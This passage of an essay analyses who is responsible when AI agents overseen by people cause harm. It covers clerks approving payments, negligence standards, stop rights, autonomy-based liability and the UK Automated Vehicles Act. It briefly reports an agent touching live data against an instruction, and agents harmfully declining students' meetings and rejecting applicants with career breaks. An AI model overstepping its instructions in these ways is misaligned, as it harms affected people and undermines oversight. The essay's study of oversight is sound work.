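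In *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem*, Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone (2026) worry about the opposite of Elish's moral crumple zone. They argue that when a company writes about an agent's "judgment" or "compliance", it shifts responsibility to something that cannot bear it, so nobody is held responsible. They want companies to be able to trace every output to a named person. This would help victims, but a company that has to name someone for each of three hundred payments will probably name the clerk. The rule would work better if the company had to name whoever configured the agent and decided to use it, and Lasser-Chere and colleagues do emphasise the role of those people.

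The main reply is that blame can deter only behaviour that people can change. The threat of dismissal will not help a clerk fit 25 hours of phone calls into a day. Blame can also hide the fault in the design. A firm that has dismissed the clerk has an explanation for the loss and less reason to ask about the green ticks, so the next clerk gets the same screen and the same three hundred payments.

 

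Both arguments are right, but they apply to different overseers. Blaming a clerk who clicked past a rare warning may make other clerks more careful, but blaming someone who had no time to act changes nothing. Victims need someone to answer to them, but the firm or the designer can do that just as well as the overseer and usually has more to explain.

### Responsibility for earlier choices

Baum and colleagues trace most of the responsibility to choices people make before an agent starts work. Someone who puts an agent to work must guard against the harms it could cause, just as a driver must guard against collisions and a surgeon against injuries during an operation. With a fast agent, that person does this through the rules and reviews Baum and colleagues propose.

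In Baum and colleagues' example, the agent that handles a research leader's correspondence also declines meetings for her. Each refusal has a sensible reason, but over a week most of them go to students who need supervision. She could not have seen this pattern in any single refusal. Baum and colleagues would ask whether her rules reflected her duties as a supervisor, and whether she reviewed the agent's work often enough for the risks involved.

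They distinguish being answerable from being to blame. The overseer owes the students an explanation even if she did nothing wrong. She might justify the refusals, or admit that her rules were poor but show that she could not reasonably have known this. She is open to blame only if she can do neither. If the agent ignored good rules, its designer must answer for the refusals.

The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that nobody can answer for a harm they had no opportunity to foresee. Baum and colleagues reply that the person in charge of the agent had that opportunity earlier, when they could have taken precautions. This reply is convincing for someone who chose the agent and wrote its rules, but much less so for the clerk, who did neither. Their account deliberately covers only one person in charge of an agent, and leaves out organisations and shared oversight. If it were extended to the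 property-management firm, the explanation would have to come mainly from the manager who introduced the agent.

Baum and colleagues also reject the idea that holding one person more responsible makes another less responsible. The manager and the designer could each be fully answerable for the same loss. Comparative fault, however, divides damages among the parties, and Baum and colleagues leave the question of who pays to the law. Their distinction would also be hard to maintain at work, since a clerk asked to "account for" a payment will reasonably expect a disciplinary hearing.

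They conclude that if nobody can properly oversee an agent, the responsible choice is to postpone using it. That would spare an overseer from accepting an impossible role, but the employer usually decides whether to postpone.

### Time, training and authority

The most direct reform would forbid firms from assigning oversight without the means to do it. The AI Act will require something like this for high-risk systems. Htin would go further and treat a deployer as negligent if it put a person in charge of a system without designing the job around what people can do. The deployer would have to train overseers on how the system fails as well as how it works. In risky uses, it might also have to slow overseers down. For instance, a judge could write down reasons for a sentence before seeing an algorithm's risk score.

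This would protect both overseers and victims. The clerk's client could sue the firm for its own bad planning without showing that the clerk was careless. But at two minutes each, three hundred payments take ten hours to check, so the firm would have to pay a second clerk and might decide that the agent was no longer worth having. That would be reasonable for large payments but wasteful for orders of office stationery.

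But some overseers cannot do their job, however well they are trained. Htin gives the example of an AI system that detects tumours from patterns no doctor can see, which leaves the doctor with nothing to check.

### A right to stop the system

A stop button gives an overseer less control if they can be punished for using it. Medsker and Virmani argue that real authority to refuse requires an explanation of the agent's proposed action and whether anyone can reverse it, enough time to consider it, and software that enforces the refusal. Lemkin's instruction not to touch live data failed because the software didn't enforce it. Medsker and Virmani also want to protect operators from liability for harm that operators can't prevent, but they don't propose a rule against punishing those who stop an agent.

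EU law already protects data protection officers from dismissal for doing their job, but its 1989 directive on workplace safety may be a closer model. Under that directive, workers who act to avert serious and imminent danger when they cannot reach their superior must not suffer for it unless they were careless. A similar rule could protect an HR officer who halted the recruitment agent because it seemed to be rejecting people with career breaks, even if the officer turned out to be wrong.

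Employers would pay for some unnecessary stoppages and might struggle to discipline someone who stopped the agent out of spite. Limiting the protection to reasonable concerns would mostly solve these problems. A larger weakness is that the right doesn't protect an overseer who misses a problem. It could even make their position worse, because Arnestad and colleagues found that people blame a human more when a manual mode exists, even if the human had no time to use it.

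### What an attentive person could have done

Courts could also judge overseers by what an attentive person could have achieved in the same job, with the same screen and workload. Htin uses a formula from the American judge Learned Hand, under which someone is negligent if they skip a precaution whose burden (B) is less than the probability of the harm it would prevent (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L.

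Applying the formula to invented figures shows why the clerk's case is difficult. Suppose the clerk's time costs $25 an hour and a call to a supplier takes five minutes. Suppose also that four payments a day involve changed bank details, one change in 1,000 is forged, and each forgery costs $100,000. The expected loss is $400 a day.

| Precaution | Cost per day | Expected loss prevented per day |
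|---|---|---|
| Call all 300 suppliers | $625 | $400 |
| Have the agent flag changed details, and call those 4 suppliers | About $8, plus the cost of adding the flag | $400 |

Calling everyone costs more than it saves, so the clerk was not negligent for failing to do it. Calling the four suppliers is clearly worthwhile, but the clerk needed the designer or the firm to pick them out. (A clerk who could easily have spotted the four alone would have a weaker defence.)

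After the fraud, everyone knows which payment was forged, so the choice seems to have been between a $2 phone call and a $100,000 loss. Htin warns that courts are prone to this kind of hindsight, particularly with AI, because even its designers may be unable to reconstruct why it failed. Testing how often ordinary reviewers miss problems could help a court resist it. If five in six people miss a dangerous command, as in Anthropic's experiment, missing one is weak evidence that an overseer was unusually careless. But common behaviour can still be unreasonable. In a 1932 case about tugboats without working radios, Hand himself ruled that a whole industry could be careless.

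This standard would protect overseers who did as well as anyone could, but it could leave victims worse off. An employer is vicariously liable only if its employee did something wrong, so a client who cannot prove that the clerk was negligent must prove that the firm itself was negligent. Htin would help victims by presuming that the designer was negligent when an AI system causes a harm nobody can explain, unless the designer had followed a recognised safety standard. But a designer could complete all the paperwork and still sell an agent with three hundred identical green ticks.

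### Moving liability to designers as autonomy rises

Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from a European think tank, proposes five levels of autonomy for agents. An agent's level depends on its range of tasks, whether the user or the system decides when and how to act, and which outside tools it can use. At the lowest levels, an agent performs narrow tasks under close supervision, and the user carries most of the liability. At level five, it chooses and carries out tasks with little human involvement, and developers carry more of the liability. The brief is less clear about the middle levels, since responsibility starts to move at levels three and four according to its summary, but a later passage leaves users in charge up to level three.

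The scheme would protect people who have little control over an agent and give designers a reason to build better controls. Interface suggests that designers facing a stricter standard at level five might prefer to sell agents with explicit control points, such as user approval for payments. But the clerk already had a control point of this kind. A designer could add an "approve" button that lowers the agent's official level and leaves the user liable without giving anyone more real control. The levels would have to depend on what users catch in practice, and Interface acknowledges that measuring autonomy is an open problem.

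Interface also groups everyone outside the developer's side as "users", which would include both the clerk and the firm, although only the firm chose the agent. It argues for keeping some liability on users because they might deploy an autonomous agent carelessly if they paid nothing for its mistakes. That is a good reason to hold the firm liable, but it does not apply to an employee who had no say in deploying the agent.

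Interface suggests that strict liability, which applies even when no one was careless, may be appropriate for the most autonomous agents. Htin objects that it would burden innovation by making developers pay for rare failures they could not foresee, and could stifle open-source projects. This objection is strongest for small developers who give their software away, and much weaker for a company that sells a payment agent.

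### Britain's immunity for users of self-driving cars

Interface drew on the UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, under which a person's criminal liability depends on whether they or the car is driving. The government must first authorise the car as able to drive itself safely and legally without anyone monitoring it. When its self-driving feature is on, the person in the driving seat becomes the "user-in-charge" and commits no offence through the way the car drives, even if it drives dangerously or carelessly, speeds or runs a red light. McCormick (2022) explains in *The Law Commission publishes Automated Vehicles report* that, under the proposal behind the Act, a company answers to a regulator for how each car drives.

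The user must still hold a licence and stay awake, sober and in the driving seat. They need not watch the road and may use the car's built-in screen, but not a phone, according to the Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*.

If the car needs the user to drive, it issues a "transition demand", a warning that gives them a set time to take over. The car must keep driving safely during that time and deal safely with a user who does not respond. International rules for automated lane-keeping systems require at least ten seconds, but the Act leaves the length to later rules. If the car creates a danger and then hands over control, the user remains protected unless they drive worse than a "careful and competent driver" would in the circumstances.

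The immunity has four exceptions:

- the time to take over has run out, unless the offence results from the car's failure to deal safely with a user who did not respond;
- the user has left the car, and the offence is about where it is parked or standing;
- the car has used a road without someone paying the toll or charge;
- someone has deliberately tampered with the car to make it drive itself where it is not authorised to, and the user did this or knew about it.

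A user who claims the immunity must prove that they were the user-in-charge at the time and that the period for taking over had not ended. That could be difficult without the car's data, so the protection depends partly on what the company records and shares.

None of this protects drivers yet. CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* puts full implementation, including the authorisation of cars, in the second half of 2027. The part of the Act on permits for automated passenger services has been in force since 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026* (2026). But Popa's *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (2026) reported in September that London's first such service runs on ordinary private-hire licences, which require a human driver. The draft safety principles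 leave the handover, the most important detail for users, to other rules, so it is still undecided.

The Act would not have helped the American drivers convicted after fatal crashes, because Kevin Aziz Riad's Autopilot required constant supervision and Rafaela Vasquez was testing a prototype. British marketing rules that start on 7 January 2027 also aim to separate cars that drive themselves from those that only assist a driver, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026).

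### Is there a handover point in an office?

Most office agents have no equivalent of the transition demand. A car making that demand hands over one task, driving, to someone who has passed a test in it. The payment agent asks the clerk for approval three hundred times a day, and the clerk remains formally in charge throughout. No authority has certified that the agent can work safely without supervision, and Interface accepts that nobody has yet defined what being "in charge" of an agent means.

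A firm could create a handover point for some tasks. For example, the payment agent could pass the clerk only the payments with changed bank details and make the rest alone. The clerk would then be responsible for the payments passed on, provided there were few enough to check, but not for the rest. If the clerk did not respond, the payment would wait. Britain's Act similarly requires a car to cope with a user who does nothing.

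This works only if the agent detects that it needs help. The recruitment agent might never request it, even if it kept rejecting people with career breaks. A rule modelled on the Act would then protect the HR officer and leave the companies responsible for the pattern. That seems fair, as long as a rejected applicant can find out about the pattern and make a claim.

The Act's separate scheme for cars with no user-in-charge may be a better model for such agents. It makes a licensed company responsible for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. A similar scheme for offices would make the firm responsible for supervising the agent, however it divided the work among its staff. It would also have to limit how the firm could punish those staff afterwards, because the British immunity only prevents prosecution, and the clerk's main risk is dismissal.
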